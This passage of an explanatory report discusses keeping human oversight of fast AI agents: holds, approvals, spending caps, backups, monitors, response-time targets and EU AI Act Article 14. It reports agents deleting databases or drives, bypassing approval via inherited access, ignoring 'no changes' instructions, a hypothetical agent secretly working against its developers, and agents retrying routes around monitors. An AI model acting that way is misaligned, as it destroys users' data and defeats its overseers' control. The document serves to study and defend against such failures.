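| Stakes | Handling sensitive financial data, altering critical code, affecting someone's health | Scheduling, summarising, writing a short biography |
| Reversibility | Moving money, deleting data, sending messages | Working in an isolated test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Choosing and combining its own tools, keeping memory between sessions | Following preset workflows |

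This is a sensible starting point, but whether an action is reversible depends on how the agent performs it. Railway's customers, for example, could undo a deletion made through its website but not one made through its API. The table counts refunds as irreversible because they move money, yet staff in the billing example could reverse every one. For each way an agent can perform an action, the company needs to know how long the action can still be undone, and how that compares with the time its overseers take to notice and reverse an error.

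*Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes a test for which actions a machine may take without waiting for approval. An accountable person sets an "action envelope" in advance, containing only actions that are reversible "on a timescale the organisation can tolerate". The machine may take these actions at full speed, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and the machine may not take it if there is no time to get approval.

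Partnership on AI recommends combining controls that work before an action, during it and across several steps, because none catches everything.

| Measure | What it improves | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Number of wrong actions per minute | A single disastrous action |
| Holding period | Number of wrong actions that take effect before the stop | Errors nobody finds |
| Approval before an irreversible action | Chance of catching the error before it happens | Errors the reviewer approves |
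| Narrow permissions and spending caps | Harm per action and total harm | Errors within the permitted limits |
| Saved states | Time to correction | Effects on other people and systems |
| Automated detection | Detection latency and time to stop | Errors the software misses |

**Holds and approvals.** Requiring approval is safer than a hold, because a held action goes ahead if nobody looks at it. But approval is practical only for rare actions. At 20 seconds per decision, approving the billing agent's 1,800 refunds an hour would occupy ten people full time. Approval also depends on the reviewers' judgement, since a reviewer who recognises only four in ten wrong refunds will approve the other six.

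Approval steps can fail in other ways, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues found in their collection of incidents. An agent may skip the step, or the company may not have required approval for the operation that mattered. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It deleted and recreated part of the system, taking a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

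Neither a hold nor an approval has to stop all of the agent's work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the held action and checking them against current information before they resume. The billing agent could keep answering other customers while a refund waits, but it should not yet tell the customer awaiting the refund that the money is on its way. Companies also have less reason to remove a hold if it causes less disruption.

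An agent can disobey an instruction, so instructions don't limit what it can do. The founder of one company had told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, but it deleted the production database. At PocketOS, an agent deleted stored data using a token that had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. A token without that permission would have prevented the deletion, however slowly people reacted.

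A spending cap also limits losses from errors that nobody notices, which holds and faster responses cannot do. If the payment system caps refunds at $1,000 an hour, the billing agent can lose at most 20 refunds' worth an hour. But the cap resets every hour, so an error that goes unnoticed for a day could still cost $24,000.

Backups have to be kept longer than errors usually stay hidden. In the everyday agent system described earlier, people took up to 60 days to discover a failure. If a company with such a system kept its backups for only 30 days, every copy might contain the error. Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't access them. While clearing the cache for one project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and most attempts to recover the data failed.

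**Automated detection.** Suppose software stops the billing agent within five seconds in 90 percent of failures, and the overseer needs the usual 450 seconds in the rest. The average number of wrong refunds per failure falls from 225 to about 25, and more than 90 percent of those come from the failures the software missed. The true average would probably be higher, because errors the software misses may also be harder for a person to see. False alarms also create work. If the software wrongly paused 1 percent of correct refunds, someone would have to deal with 18 pauses an hour.

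### Whether people can keep control of fast agents

Some researchers think that good design can make human correction adequate even for very fast agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle called interruptibility, which means that people should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent, or reverse its actions, at any point. The agent should not be able to tamper with the controls, which should work outside its reasoning and allow a graded response, from slowing the agent down to isolating it or shutting it off.

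Graded controls let an overseer act on a suspicion. If she could slow the billing agent to one refund every 20 seconds as soon as she noticed something odd, 157 wrong refunds would go out instead of 225. If her suspicion was mistaken, she would have delayed only a few customers.

The best argument for this view is that people don't need to react quickly if the consequences can be delayed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies it to a coding agent that secretly works against its developers. The agent's code could reach a product before anyone shut the agent down, so the paper proposes using nothing it writes until that work has passed review. The delay that matters is then the one before release, not a person's reaction time. If reviewers discover the problem later, they trace everything the agent has contributed since the last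 clean version, withdraw it and check it again.

This argument is sound for work that can wait, but the protection then depends on how many errors reviewers catch rather than how quickly they work. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the burden of oversight can also undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works by itself. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, Anthropic has reported that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80 percent of their time idle, waiting for a person. A company whose agents wait that long has a strong incentive to remove the waiting.

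Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents get less practice at the work and at the critical thinking that supervision needs. The agents may then get worse too. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and a tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, which would further weaken the next overseer's scrutiny.

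One reply is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but not proof that it will fail. In the coding experiment, people fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier mistakes, though a single session doesn't show what happens over months of routine work. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

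Their remedies are also more hopeful than their slogan. They propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Reviewers should not benefit when the agent's work is approved. Breaks, rotations and planted errors can work even when the overseer hasn't noticed that her attention has slipped.

Others argue that automated checks must act before any person does. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists enough time to act as one condition of meaningful human control, and cites the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that automated limits can respond to warning signs before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards prevent a dangerous action without detecting anything. For failures as fast as the PocketOS deletion, automated checks clearly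 must act first.

Automated checks have weaknesses that people must deal with. Monitors that block actions generally do so one at a time, according to Pistillo and colleagues, so an agent can keep trying other routes. Monitors can also raise far more alerts than people can read. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that pace, if one incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, people would take almost two years to review them. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody has shown by how much.

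Monitoring every action closely is expensive. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend concentrating close monitoring where the risk is highest. They cite Anthropic's filters for harmful model outputs, which once added 23 percent to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged.

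To the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them, Srikumar, who also led the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen reply that restrictions assume people can predict failures, while monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. This is only partly true, because a company can cap a billing agent's refunds at $1,000 an hour without predicting why the agent will go wrong. But the company still has to think of the harm, and the spread of confidential information is harder to cap than refunds. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

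### Response time as a target

A company that measures its overseers' response times may want to set a target for them, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, meaning they tend to become less informative once people try to improve them. The company could also use the data in performance reviews, which would give overseers a reason to improve their response times at the expense of their work.

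Obvious errors can make an overseer's average detection time look good. Suppose an agent makes ten obvious errors, which the overseer notices in one minute each, and ten subtle ones, which take her 20 minutes each. Her mean time to notice an error is 10.5 minutes. If the agent starts making 40 obvious errors instead of ten, the mean falls to 4.8 minutes, although the agent has become worse and she is no faster. If the company instead installs a filter that prevents all the obvious errors, the mean rises to 20 minutes, even though there are fewer errors.

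A target can also encourage people to stop the agent too readily. When the billing overseer suspects an error, spending 120 seconds on diagnosis lets another 60 wrong refunds through if she is right, which costs $3,000. Suppose stopping a healthy agent costs $500. If p is the probability that the error is real, stopping first is cheaper on average when:

p × $3,000 > (1 − p) × $500

That is true whenever p is above 14 percent, so she should stop the agent on a fairly weak suspicion. If a needless stop cost $30,000, she would have to be 91 percent sure. A speed target does not include needless stops, so it encourages her to act on less evidence in both cases.

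Holding periods could also make overseers slower to respond. Drivers in the take-over experiments took longer when they knew they had more time, although nobody has tested this with overseers of AI agents. If the ten-minute hold led the billing overseer to take five minutes longer, she would stop the agent after 750 seconds and 75 wrong refunds would go out. That is a third of the number without the hold, so the hold would still be worth having despite her much slower response.

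When the clock starts also matters. If the target covers only the time from a monitor's alert to a person's response, the company can meet it by making the monitor less sensitive. The monitor would then raise fewer and clearer alerts, which people would answer quickly, and errors that never triggered an alert would not count.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report their review times together with the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. Such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, but reporting both figures is still much better than setting a target for time alone. Companies should also report the number of needless stops and, where the time budget is known, the share of all errors that overseers stopped within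 it.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that governments could use response times without setting a target for them. If a surge of alerts lengthens response times, the reviewers may be overwhelmed, and a government could treat the increase as a warning that it needs to step in.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems but sets no response time. These include AI used for hiring, for credit scoring, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. An ordinary refund agent would probably not qualify.

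Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
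- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

As the billing example showed, a stop button alone covers little of the time between an error and its correction. Article 14 also requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks, so a provider whose agent can do irreversible harm in nine seconds would struggle to argue that a button makes oversight effective. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that agents taking irreversible actions need confirmation prompts before high-impact steps, a way to undo actions where technically feasible, and limits on autonomy that the organisation using the agent can adjust. But Article 14 doesn't specify a time in seconds or a share of errors caught that inspectors could check a design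 against.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Providers of AI agents often replace the underlying model within months, so they may lose this exemption quickly if regulators treat that as a significant change.
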